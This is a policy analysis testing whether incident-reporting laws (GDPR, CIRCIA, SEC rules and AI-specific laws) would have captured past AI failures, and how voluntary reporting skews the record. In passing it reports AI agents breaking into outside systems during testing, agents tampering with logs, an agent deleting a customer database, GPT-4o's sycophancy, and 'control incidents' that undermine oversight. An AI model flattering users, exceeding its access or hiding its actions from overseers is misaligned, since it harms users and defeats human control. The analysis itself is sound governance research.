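The most serious objection is that a company setting its own baseline can choose one that suits it, even without being dishonest. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its categories and methods keep changing. If a better detector raised the measured rate from 0.07% to 0.09%, the company could reasonably attribute the increase to better measurement. If a looser definition lowered the rate to 0.05%, that could hide a real rise. A regulator could deal with this by requiring the company to run the old and new methods side by side for a few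 months.

A baseline set when harm is already high is harder to deal with. If OpenAI had set one in May 2025, after the rollback, it would have measured the March version of GPT-4o, whose users had been writing to Altman about the mysteries of the universe. Their condition would have counted as normal, and only something worse would have triggered a report. This is a good reason to combine a baseline with a fixed upper limit, though someone would have to decide how many psychotic episodes a week are acceptable.

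Reports from outside the companies could provide a check. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that adverse event systems like those for medicines can reveal patterns that testing misses. They would make reports compulsory only for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary for lesser harms, so most psychological harm would be reported only if someone chose to report it. Hospitals are a promising source because they see patients whether or not a developer has noticed a problem. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases were people having their first psychotic episode. A developer would struggle to learn this from its chat logs, which include a user's medical history only if the user mentions it.

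## Would data leaks have met a "substantial" or "material" threshold?

A data leak is much easier to report than a slow rise in psychological harm, because it usually has a start and an end, and the company's logs often show whose data got out. Governments also required notices about leaks long before they wrote any AI laws. Those laws mostly leave the company to decide whether a leak creates a "risk" to people, or whether it is "substantial" or "material", rather than setting a fixed number.

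### Three older thresholds

Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article doesn't define how much risk requires a notice, but a company that can't show that harm is unlikely has to report, and it can send missing details later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting these notices to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The original text was in force when all three leaks in the test set happened.

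The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA, is an American law about attacks on and failures of computer systems. It tells a federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to write rules under which companies in critical sectors must report a "substantial cyber incident". CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) define a cyber incident as an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) points out that this covers only actual impact, so a near miss doesn't count. An incident is substantial if it leads to any one of these:

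- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised hosting provider or supply chain.

Defining "substantial" partly as a "substantial loss" gives a company little guidance. The last of the four criteria has no severity condition, as quoted in *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*, a response to the proposal from the credit union group NAFCU. Copying one confidential file by hacking the company's cloud provider would meet that criterion, while stealing the same file directly from the company might not meet any of the four.

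No private company has to report under CIRCIA yet. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the White House had been reviewing the rule since 1 October. Companies would have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. The government has not released the final text, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so a back-test has to use the 2024 proposal. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow that proposal, and the final rule may capture less.

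Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, a public notice of important events, within four business days of deciding it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC counts accidental exposure of customer data as a cybersecurity incident. It also lets a series of related events count together, which California's "single incident" rule does not.

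### Verdicts on the leaks

The shared chats have two rows in this table because OpenAI and xAI handled sharing differently. The last column covers the American frontier laws, the FRONTIER Act, and the EU AI Act.

| Leak | GDPR | CIRCIA (2024 proposal) | SEC | AI-specific laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | Captured | Arguable | Missed | Missed |
| Shared ChatGPT chats, 2025 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
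| Shared Grok chats, 2025 | Arguable | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Arguable | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The SEC's rule missed all of them for the same reason: none of the companies had listed shares when its leak happened.

### The ChatGPT bug

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and then found that the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), an order by Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, lists the exposed data as names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards.

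The GDPR's threshold captured this leak because OpenAI could hardly have shown that harm was unlikely. A stranger with someone's name, email address and last four card digits could write a convincing fake billing message, and a chat title can reveal an illness or a planned divorce. OpenAI knew about the chat titles on 20 March, so its notice was due by 23 March, whether or not it had found the payment problem by then.

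The company had no EU office at the time. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, four days after the leak, according to the judgment of Rome's civil court (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). A company without an EU office has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. The Italian regulator learned of the leak from the press rather than from the company.

The Italian regulator responded to much more than the leak. On 30 March it issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because the company had no age checks and had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the regulator suspended the order on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included failing to notify it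 of the leak, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole order a year later. Ireland's authority had become OpenAI's lead supervisor on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Italian regulator argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the regulator should have transferred the case to Ireland.

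ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) stresses that the judges did not examine the alleged violations, so the annulment does not show that OpenAI was free not to report the leak. Three years after the leak, no court had ruled on a notice due within three days, which shows how little a short deadline can achieve without quick enforcement. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the European record as a single fine, which did not stand.

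It is arguable whether CIRCIA's proposed rule would have covered the bug. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* explains that an incident's cause doesn't affect whether it is substantial, so an accident can qualify. Users also had no authority to see one another's chat titles. But a "substantial loss" of confidentiality could mean one that affects many people, exposes very sensitive data, or both. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library, but it seems too broad to call that a supply chain compromise. The proposal requires an incident within the supply chain, and a coding mistake in a library is not an attack on or breach of its supplier.

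OpenAI might also have been exempt because of its size. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* describes exemptions for companies below a size limit of 100 to 1,500 employees, depending on the industry, and OpenAI had a few hundred in early 2023.

If OpenAI had been a listed company, the leak could have become material under the SEC's rule within a fortnight, even though the leaked data hadn't changed. Few investors would have cared on 20 March about chat titles and partial card numbers. By the end of the month, OpenAI had lost access to a large European market, which investors might well have considered important.

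### Is a leak caused by a user setting a breach?

In July 2025, journalists found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them very personal. Users had created links to the conversations and ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI soon removed the option because people were sharing things by accident. In August, more than 370,000 Grok conversations turned up in search results. Users had pressed a share button, but xAI had not warned them that search engines could list the resulting pages.

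The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure. That definition does not cover the ChatGPT chats, because OpenAI's security worked and the users chose to publish them, even if some regretted it or had skimmed the label.

A user who shares a chat about a friend's depression arguably can't give permission on the friend's behalf. But that problem concerns the user's choice and perhaps the design of the box, neither of which is a failure of security. The GDPR covers design separately in Article 25, which requires companies to ensure that personal data does not, by default, become available to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention. A company that violates Article 25 may be fined but has no duty to report the violation.

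The Grok case is harder to decide. A user who presses "share" to send a chat to a colleague has authorised disclosure to that colleague, but probably not to everyone who uses Google. If "breach of security" means that a safeguard failed or an intruder got past it, xAI had nothing to report. But if it means any failure to keep data from people who shouldn't see it, xAI had to report the leak, since 370,000 conversations would almost certainly include some that could harm the users who wrote them.

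The broader reading is fairer to users, because a misleading button and a misconfigured server have the same result for them. It would be hard to apply within 72 hours, though, because a company would have to conclude that its own wording had misled people, and the designers who approved the wording are unlikely to think so. CIRCIA is simpler to apply here, because the search engines read pages that OpenAI and xAI had opened to them and so did not act "without lawful authority".

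### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and people mostly watch. Soon after its launch in early 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz found that outsiders could reach its database, which held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens that agents use to log in. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of Wiz's warning.

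The GDPR applied only if Moltbook was "offering" its service to people in the EU, which means targeting them rather than just being accessible to them. If the law applied, Moltbook could say that the researchers did not intend to misuse the data, but it could call harm unlikely only if it also had logs showing that nobody with worse intentions had accessed the data before them.

Of the three leaks, Moltbook's best fits CIRCIA's "substantial loss" of confidentiality, because so much of the database was open. According to JD Supra, the proposed rule excludes good-faith security testing only if the system's owner asked for it, and Moltbook had not invited the researchers. The rule would still not have covered the leak, because Moltbook was a tiny venture, probably below the size limit and hard to describe as critical infrastructure.

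The AI-specific laws would not have captured this leak or the others either. The leaks exposed customers' data rather than model weights, and no model got out of control, so they don't meet even the FRONTIER Act's looser triggers. In the EU, a leak of personal data could fit the rights clause, as Grok's sexualised images arguably did, but the faults here were in ordinary code (a share button and a database) rather than in a model.

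Most of these misses are not defects in the AI laws, because privacy law covers such leaks. Moltbook is a partial exception because a stolen token gives control of an agent, and some people let their agents read their email or run programs on their computers. A breach notice includes the number of people whose data leaked, but little about how many agents a thief could have taken over. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm from the exposure at two to three on their five-level scale, but the potential harm at four to five. The exposure qualified as an "alert" under their near-miss criterion.

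### What listed companies told their investors

The SEC's rule did not apply to any of the three leaks, so the leaks can't show how companies interpret "material" in practice. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) provides some evidence from listed companies. Chincholikar and Chawla took 1,389 entries dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies with shares listed in the US. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and Form 8-K notices from the following twelve months. They fixed their categories and main analysis in advance.

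| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases, and in the rest it matched just one. For example, a company whose chatbot had leaked private data might have warned investors about chatbots or about privacy without connecting the two.

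Most of the few disclosed incidents had cost a lot or ended up in court. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless-car company. The researchers rechecked another case, over driving data from General Motors' OnStar service, and moved it from the second row to the first, bringing the first row's total to five. The filings mentioned none of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors, even through a related lawsuit.

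The result is solid for the incidents studied. When Chincholikar and Chawla removed the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remainder still had no disclosure beyond general language. They also read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents and found nothing their searches had missed.

The 1.3% figure doesn't show that companies hide 98 or 99% of their AI failures, mainly because no general American rule required them to disclose AI incidents during those years. The dedicated Form 8-K item covers only cybersecurity, so 1.3% is not a compliance rate. The database also relies on news coverage, so it misses leaks that companies dealt with quietly. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, and the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. An incident that a company admitted on its blog but not in a filing counts as undisclosed.

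### Immaterial incidents or a narrow reading?

The figure may be this low because the incidents were too small to matter to investors, or because companies read "material" so narrowly that they left out even important ones.

The companies' sizes favour the first explanation. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a $10 million incident would have equalled about 15 minutes of revenue. Chincholikar and Chawla classed 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity. The incidents with nine-figure costs appear in the filings, as one would expect if companies were applying the test honestly.

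The severe incidents give some support to the second, since only two of the 42 appeared in filings, either directly or through a legal consequence. But the researchers graded severity largely by harm to people, and a death can cost a large company very little. With only seven disclosed cases, they also had little chance of detecting a link between severity and disclosure. The test could have found a difference reliably only if severe incidents appeared in filings about seven times as often as limited ones.

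A larger study offers similar but inconclusive evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings in companies' filings. Its test was much looser, since a risk counted as covered if the company had mentioned that type of risk at all, before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of wider social harm such as disinformation. Privacy incidents fell in between, with more than half not covered. The paper suggests that harm to victims of a privacy violation becomes a cost for the company because they can complain or claim compensation.

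Some of their other results are harder to explain by cost alone. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although the legal meaning of "material" did not change. AI may have become more important to companies' finances, or their lawyers may have started to read the word more broadly once competitors did. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found a similar rise in disclosure, from 12% of the S&P 500 in 2023 to 72%. However, these warnings take little effort to write, and only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to what had happened.

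Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't tell an incident that cost nothing from one whose cost stayed hidden. Chincholikar and Chawla make no finding on materiality either. Companies hold the evidence that would separate the two explanations, in their cost estimates and lawyers' notes on why an incident was or wasn't material. The SEC could ask for these in a sample of cases. If some companies hadn't disclosed losses as large, relative to their size, as those others disclosed, a narrow reading would be the likely reason.

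Immateriality is probably the better explanation for most of the 307 incidents, but they may still have mattered to people other than investors. Investors in a huge company can reasonably ignore a leak that ruins a thousand people, so a threshold written for those investors will usually miss it.

### Vague words and fixed numbers

Vague wording works well when the seriousness of a leak depends on its contents. A threshold of 100,000 people would catch a leaked list of newsletter subscribers but miss the transcripts of forty people's therapy sessions. Under the GDPR's "risk" standard, the transcripts can count as more serious, and the standard can also cover new kinds of data. California's data breach law lists specific combinations, such as a name with a full card number or an email address with a password. The last four digits of a card don't qualify, and it is unclear whether an AI agent's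 access token counts as a password.

The drawback of this flexibility, as with the EU's rights clause, is that the company decides. Because "risk" and "material" are both vague, how much this matters depends on what the law tells a company to do when it is unsure. Under Article 33, a company that can't rule out risk must report. Under the SEC's rule, a company's four days to report start only once it concludes that an incident is material, so a company that is unsure doesn't have to report yet, though it may not delay the decision unreasonably.

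Examples can make it easier to predict how a vague word will be applied. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to define material AI incidents and suggest cases such as major outages and "errors requiring widespread customer remediation". A company would still have to decide what "widespread" means.

A fixed numerical threshold avoids arguments over what counts as "substantial" or "material", because two companies with the same facts reach the same answer and a regulator can check it later. Numbers suit leaks better than most AI failures, because the records in a database can be counted.

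But the law has to say what to count. Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens, fifteen times DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, but its 35,000 exposed email addresses are only about a third of that threshold. For the indexed chats, a company could count conversations, their authors or everyone the authors wrote about. The company may also not have the count right away. On 20 March OpenAI knew that chat titles had leaked but not that payment details had, so a threshold based on exposed card data would have seemed irrelevant that day.

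HIPAA, the American law that protects patients' records, uses a vague test to determine whether a hospital must report a breach, and a number to determine only when the report to the government is due. A hospital must report a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. If the breach affected 500 or more patients, the hospital must tell the government within 60 days of discovering it. If it affected fewer, the hospital can report it annually.

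## How does voluntary reporting skew the record?

A back-test can use only failures that became public, so it leaves out those that companies noticed but kept quiet and those that nobody noticed. If the missing failures differ from the public ones, the back-test's results will be a poor guide to what the laws would capture in practice.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. Losses compound across the stages, so if 70% of failures got through each one (an invented figure), only about 12% would reach the database.

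Even the company running a system can miss its failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### How the databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. It held 547 incidents in September 2023 (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, 2024) and 1,460 by mid-2026. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit news articles they come across and let the editors decide whether each one describes an incident. The reading habits of about a hundred people therefore strongly affect what the database contains.

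The OECD's automated monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had not necessarily found six times as many failures as the volunteers had, because it processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a separate incident. It also collects articles in which nothing has gone wrong. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition* (2026), covers a policy warning. In its explanations, the monitor classes one article about the warning as a hazard and another as background.

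Both sources miss far more cases than they count twice. Mengesha and colleagues searched them for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The volunteers' database returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases. Using OpenAI's published figures, the researchers estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but the gap is much too large for an error in that assumption to explain.

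The counts can also mislead about the trend. Matches in the volunteers' database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the number of bad conversations rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought this kind of help tripled to 12 million. On these estimates, the risk per conversation fell by almost half, but the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that the risk was falling while use grew.

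A failure is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic, new, obviously caused by AI, and harmful to an identifiable English-speaking consumer. Bing's "Sydney" had all of these features, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press has almost none. Slow harms are especially likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event to report, so its own figures probably understate them.

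Nobody can measure the whole bias without knowing the true number of failures, but parts of it are measurable. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that the share of articles on one category of risk ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. Only 20% of the 7,983 American articles in its sample dealt with safety failures and limitations of AI systems. A failure's chance of being recorded could therefore depend on where it happened.

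Reporting bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that more public interest in AI produces more reports, while familiar kinds of failure stop being news. It concludes that growing under-reporting probably outweighs the extra attention. For example, news outlets covered Replit's coding agent deleting a customer's database in July 2025, but they probably wouldn't cover the hundredth such deletion.

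### Who made the sixteen failures public?

The table gives the first public account of each failure in the test set. "Victim" means a particular person or organisation the failure harmed, and "users" means people who saw it while using the product or reading its output.

| Case | First to make it public | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Victim | Hugging Face announced the break-in. |
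| OpenAI agents' wiki edits | Outside researchers | Researchers found the agents' messages. |
| Anthropic's stray visa applications | Developer | Anthropic disclosed the applications. |
| Replit's deleted database | Victim | The customer complained online. |
| Claude-assisted espionage | Developer | Anthropic published its findings. |
| Agent that attacked a maintainer | Victim | The maintainer wrote about the attack. |
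| Bing's "Sydney" | Users | A tester complained on a public forum. |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Users | People on X saw and shared the posts. |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Court | A tribunal published its decision. |
| Warning signs before a school shooting | Journalists | A newspaper revealed the staff's debate. |
| GPT-4o sycophancy rollback | Users | People posted the flattering replies. |
| Psychological harm among ChatGPT users | Users | Users and families described individual cases. |
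| Grok's sexualised images | Users | People on X saw the images. |
| ChatGPT leak | Users | People saw strangers' chat titles. |
| Indexed shared chats | Journalists | Reporters found the chats through Google. |
| Moltbook database exposure | Outside researchers | A security company found the open database. |

Users were the first to disclose the failure in six of the sixteen cases, and victims were first in three. Developers, outside researchers and journalists were first in two each, a court in one, and government officials in none. Some of these attributions are judgement calls, because many people often posted about a failure at around the same time. The psychological harm case is the most doubtful, because OpenAI was the first to publish figures on its scale. Even if that case were credited to OpenAI, developers would have been first in only three.

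In thirteen cases, people outside the company could see at least part of the failure. The other three were much harder to see. The State Department had received Anthropic's forms, but nobody there is known to have noticed anything odd about them. The espionage victims could have found an intruder in their networks without learning that an AI agent was doing most of the work. OpenAI's debate over the future school shooter was entirely internal. The public learned about two of these three because the developer chose to publish, and about the third because a newspaper found out.

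The test set has no case that stayed entirely inside a company, such as a theft of model weights that nobody outside noticed or a model that deceived its overseers in an ordinary internal task. The weights and deception triggers in the American laws are meant to cover such events, so the back-test can't show how often those triggers would produce a report. Even the evidence that OpenAI's agents had tampered with logs came out only after their victim had gone public.

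Victims can't be relied on to report a failure when the developer doesn't. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on how such failures become public, reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during testing hadn't noticed. Anthropic disclosed the earliest break-in about three months after it happened. Three cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that Hugging Face, which caught its intruder and reconstructed what the intruder had done, may be an unusually capable victim.

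### Why candid companies look worse

The developer usually has the first evidence of a failure and the least to gain from publishing it. As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need those facts to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove what the company knew.

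Concern for reputation also discourages voluntary reporting. *The Courtesy Regime* describes a British government evaluation, begun on 25 July 2026, that recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind two of them and said the other seventeen came from another laboratory. In early August that laboratory was still unnamed, so it had received none of the bad press that OpenAI had. Anyone counting only public admissions would have attributed the problem to OpenAI alone.

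Suppose one company has 10 failures in a year, detects eight and publishes all eight. Another has 30, detects six and publishes one. The public record shows eight failures at the first company and one at the second, although the second had three times as many. The first company looks worse because it monitors better and publishes more of what it finds.

Without a duty to report, a company's silence doesn't show that it is hiding failures. It may have had none, may not have looked for any, or may have decided not to disclose them.

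Some companies publish despite these incentives. They may want to warn others, to get their own account out before a journalist does, or to persuade legislators that they can be trusted. A more cynical explanation is that a break-in by an unreleased model advertises the model's capabilities. *The Courtesy Regime* finds this explanation largely correct. It fits the Hugging Face breach better than Anthropic's disclosures, because filling in a visa form on the wrong website does little to show that a model is capable.

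### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the public in 2026

OpenAI published a full technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. Anthropic published an account of three break-ins by its models on 30 July, including the unflattering detail that they had got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. In October it disclosed the visa applications, which it had itself reported to the government, and several other unintended actions.

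The companies released these accounts when they were ready, which was sometimes late. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

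Anthropic's false homicide tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came from slow detection, which a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have fixed.

The disclosures were also incomplete. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to provide information they had requested about the three break-ins. They asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a full timeline, the complete findings of the outside review, and the results of Anthropic's experiments on what its models believed at the time. Outsiders need those results to properly check Anthropic's explanation that faulty test environments, rather than the models' intentions, were to blame.

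A company that publishes voluntarily also decides which questions to answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic had no published framework for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic still disclosed a good deal the following year, but outsiders had no stated policy they could use to check whether it had disclosed everything it should have.

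### Estimating the hidden cases from two lists

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the reasoning and notes that engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in software. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of the two lists, *m* the number of cases on both, and *N* the unknown total. If every case is equally likely to be caught, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should roughly equal the first list's share of the total:

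*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for AI incidents, so the following numbers are invented. One database lists 120 incidents from a given year and another lists 90, with 72 on both. The estimated total is 120 × 90 / 72 = 150. Together the databases hold 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different incidents, so only 12 would be missing from both.

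That estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. AI databases aren't independent because they draw on much the same news. Suppose there were 400 incidents and newspapers covered 150 of them. The first database recorded 120 of those 150 (80%) and the second recorded 90 (60%). If inclusion in one were independent of inclusion in the other among these 150, 72 incidents (48%) would be on both lists. The formula would again give 150, the number of incidents in the news, omitting the 250 that newspapers didn't cover.

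| | Incidents |
|---|---|
| True total | 400 |
| Covered by newspapers | 150 |
| Found by at least one database | 138 |
| Estimated total | 150 |
| Missing according to the estimate | 12 |
| Actually missing | 262 |

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If a researcher failed to match 12 of the 72 shared incidents because the databases described them differently, the overlap would fall to 60 and the estimate would rise to 180. The OECD monitor tends to split one incident into several entries, which makes this error a real risk.

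A better second list would come from outside the news, such as from hospital records, insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator. Researchers have done this in other fields. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) corrected the recorded rate of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The annual rate rose from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those who had been deployed, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. The gap widened because the original records had missed a larger share of the deployed patients. A comparison of AI companies could be wrong in the same way if one company's failures are more likely to become public than another's.

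More lists help because a researcher can check which of them overlap suspiciously often. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies this idea to deadly incidents at sea, using several reporting systems. But adding lists will not reveal a kind of failure that could not have appeared on any of them. If only the developer's logs show that a model deceived its overseers, the estimate must include a list based on those logs.

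### What aviation's voluntary reports can measure

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, doesn't use the reports to punish people unless they concern crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. Pilots can trust the arrangement more easily because NASA isn't the regulator.

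The system is good at finding causes. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway can explain that two signs looked alike in the rain, and one such report may be enough to get the signs changed. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often pilots make the mistake. If reports of wrong-runway approaches doubled in a year, the approaches might have doubled, or pilots might have become more likely to report them after a training course. NASA warns users not to infer from the database how common a problem is.

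Health care has had similar trouble. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting there missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

Voluntary reports can come close to a full count when many people see the same event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other systems feed reports into the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. But a dead bird on a runway is easy to notice, and people have little fear of being blamed for it. An AI agent's unauthorised login during a test, by contrast, may leave evidence only in one company's logs.

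Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many runs were checked. Anthropic could calculate a rate in July because it had reviewed a defined set of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs. The figure covers only runs in which a model might have reached the internet and failures that the reviewers recognised. It is still more informative than three voluntary reports from a company that doesn't say how many runs it checked.

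American regulators require companies to report certain self-driving car crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Researchers can compare those totals with the miles driven, but they can't make a similar comparison for AI agents because companies don't consistently publish the agents' failures or how much they are used.

### Federal demands for disclosure in autumn 2026

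In autumn 2026 the White House began asking for more disclosure, mainly through pledges and warnings. On 29 September it announced an accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court could enforce it.

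The demand that followed the visa applications was stronger. In the second week of October, the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded immediate disclosure and told companies to repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. No reporting statute or regulation backed the warning.

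At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 (120 days) to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

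A day later, CISA joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in publishing voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. These practices are the most precise part of the federal effort. As Hoefer explains, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes attacks caused mainly by an outsider's malicious instructions.

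The practices also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They include a way for companies to share both kinds of event with the three agencies, and recommendations to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes. If companies followed them, officials would start to hear about failures that stayed inside a laboratory, which are almost entirely missing from the public record. But following them is voluntary, so the reports would still come mostly from companies that monitor carefully and are willing to talk.

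Later proposals would reward reporting by the victims of attacks. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It has since recommended that agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report cyber incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This could bring in more cases like Hugging Face's, where the victim knew first, but it would do less for failures that only a developer can see.

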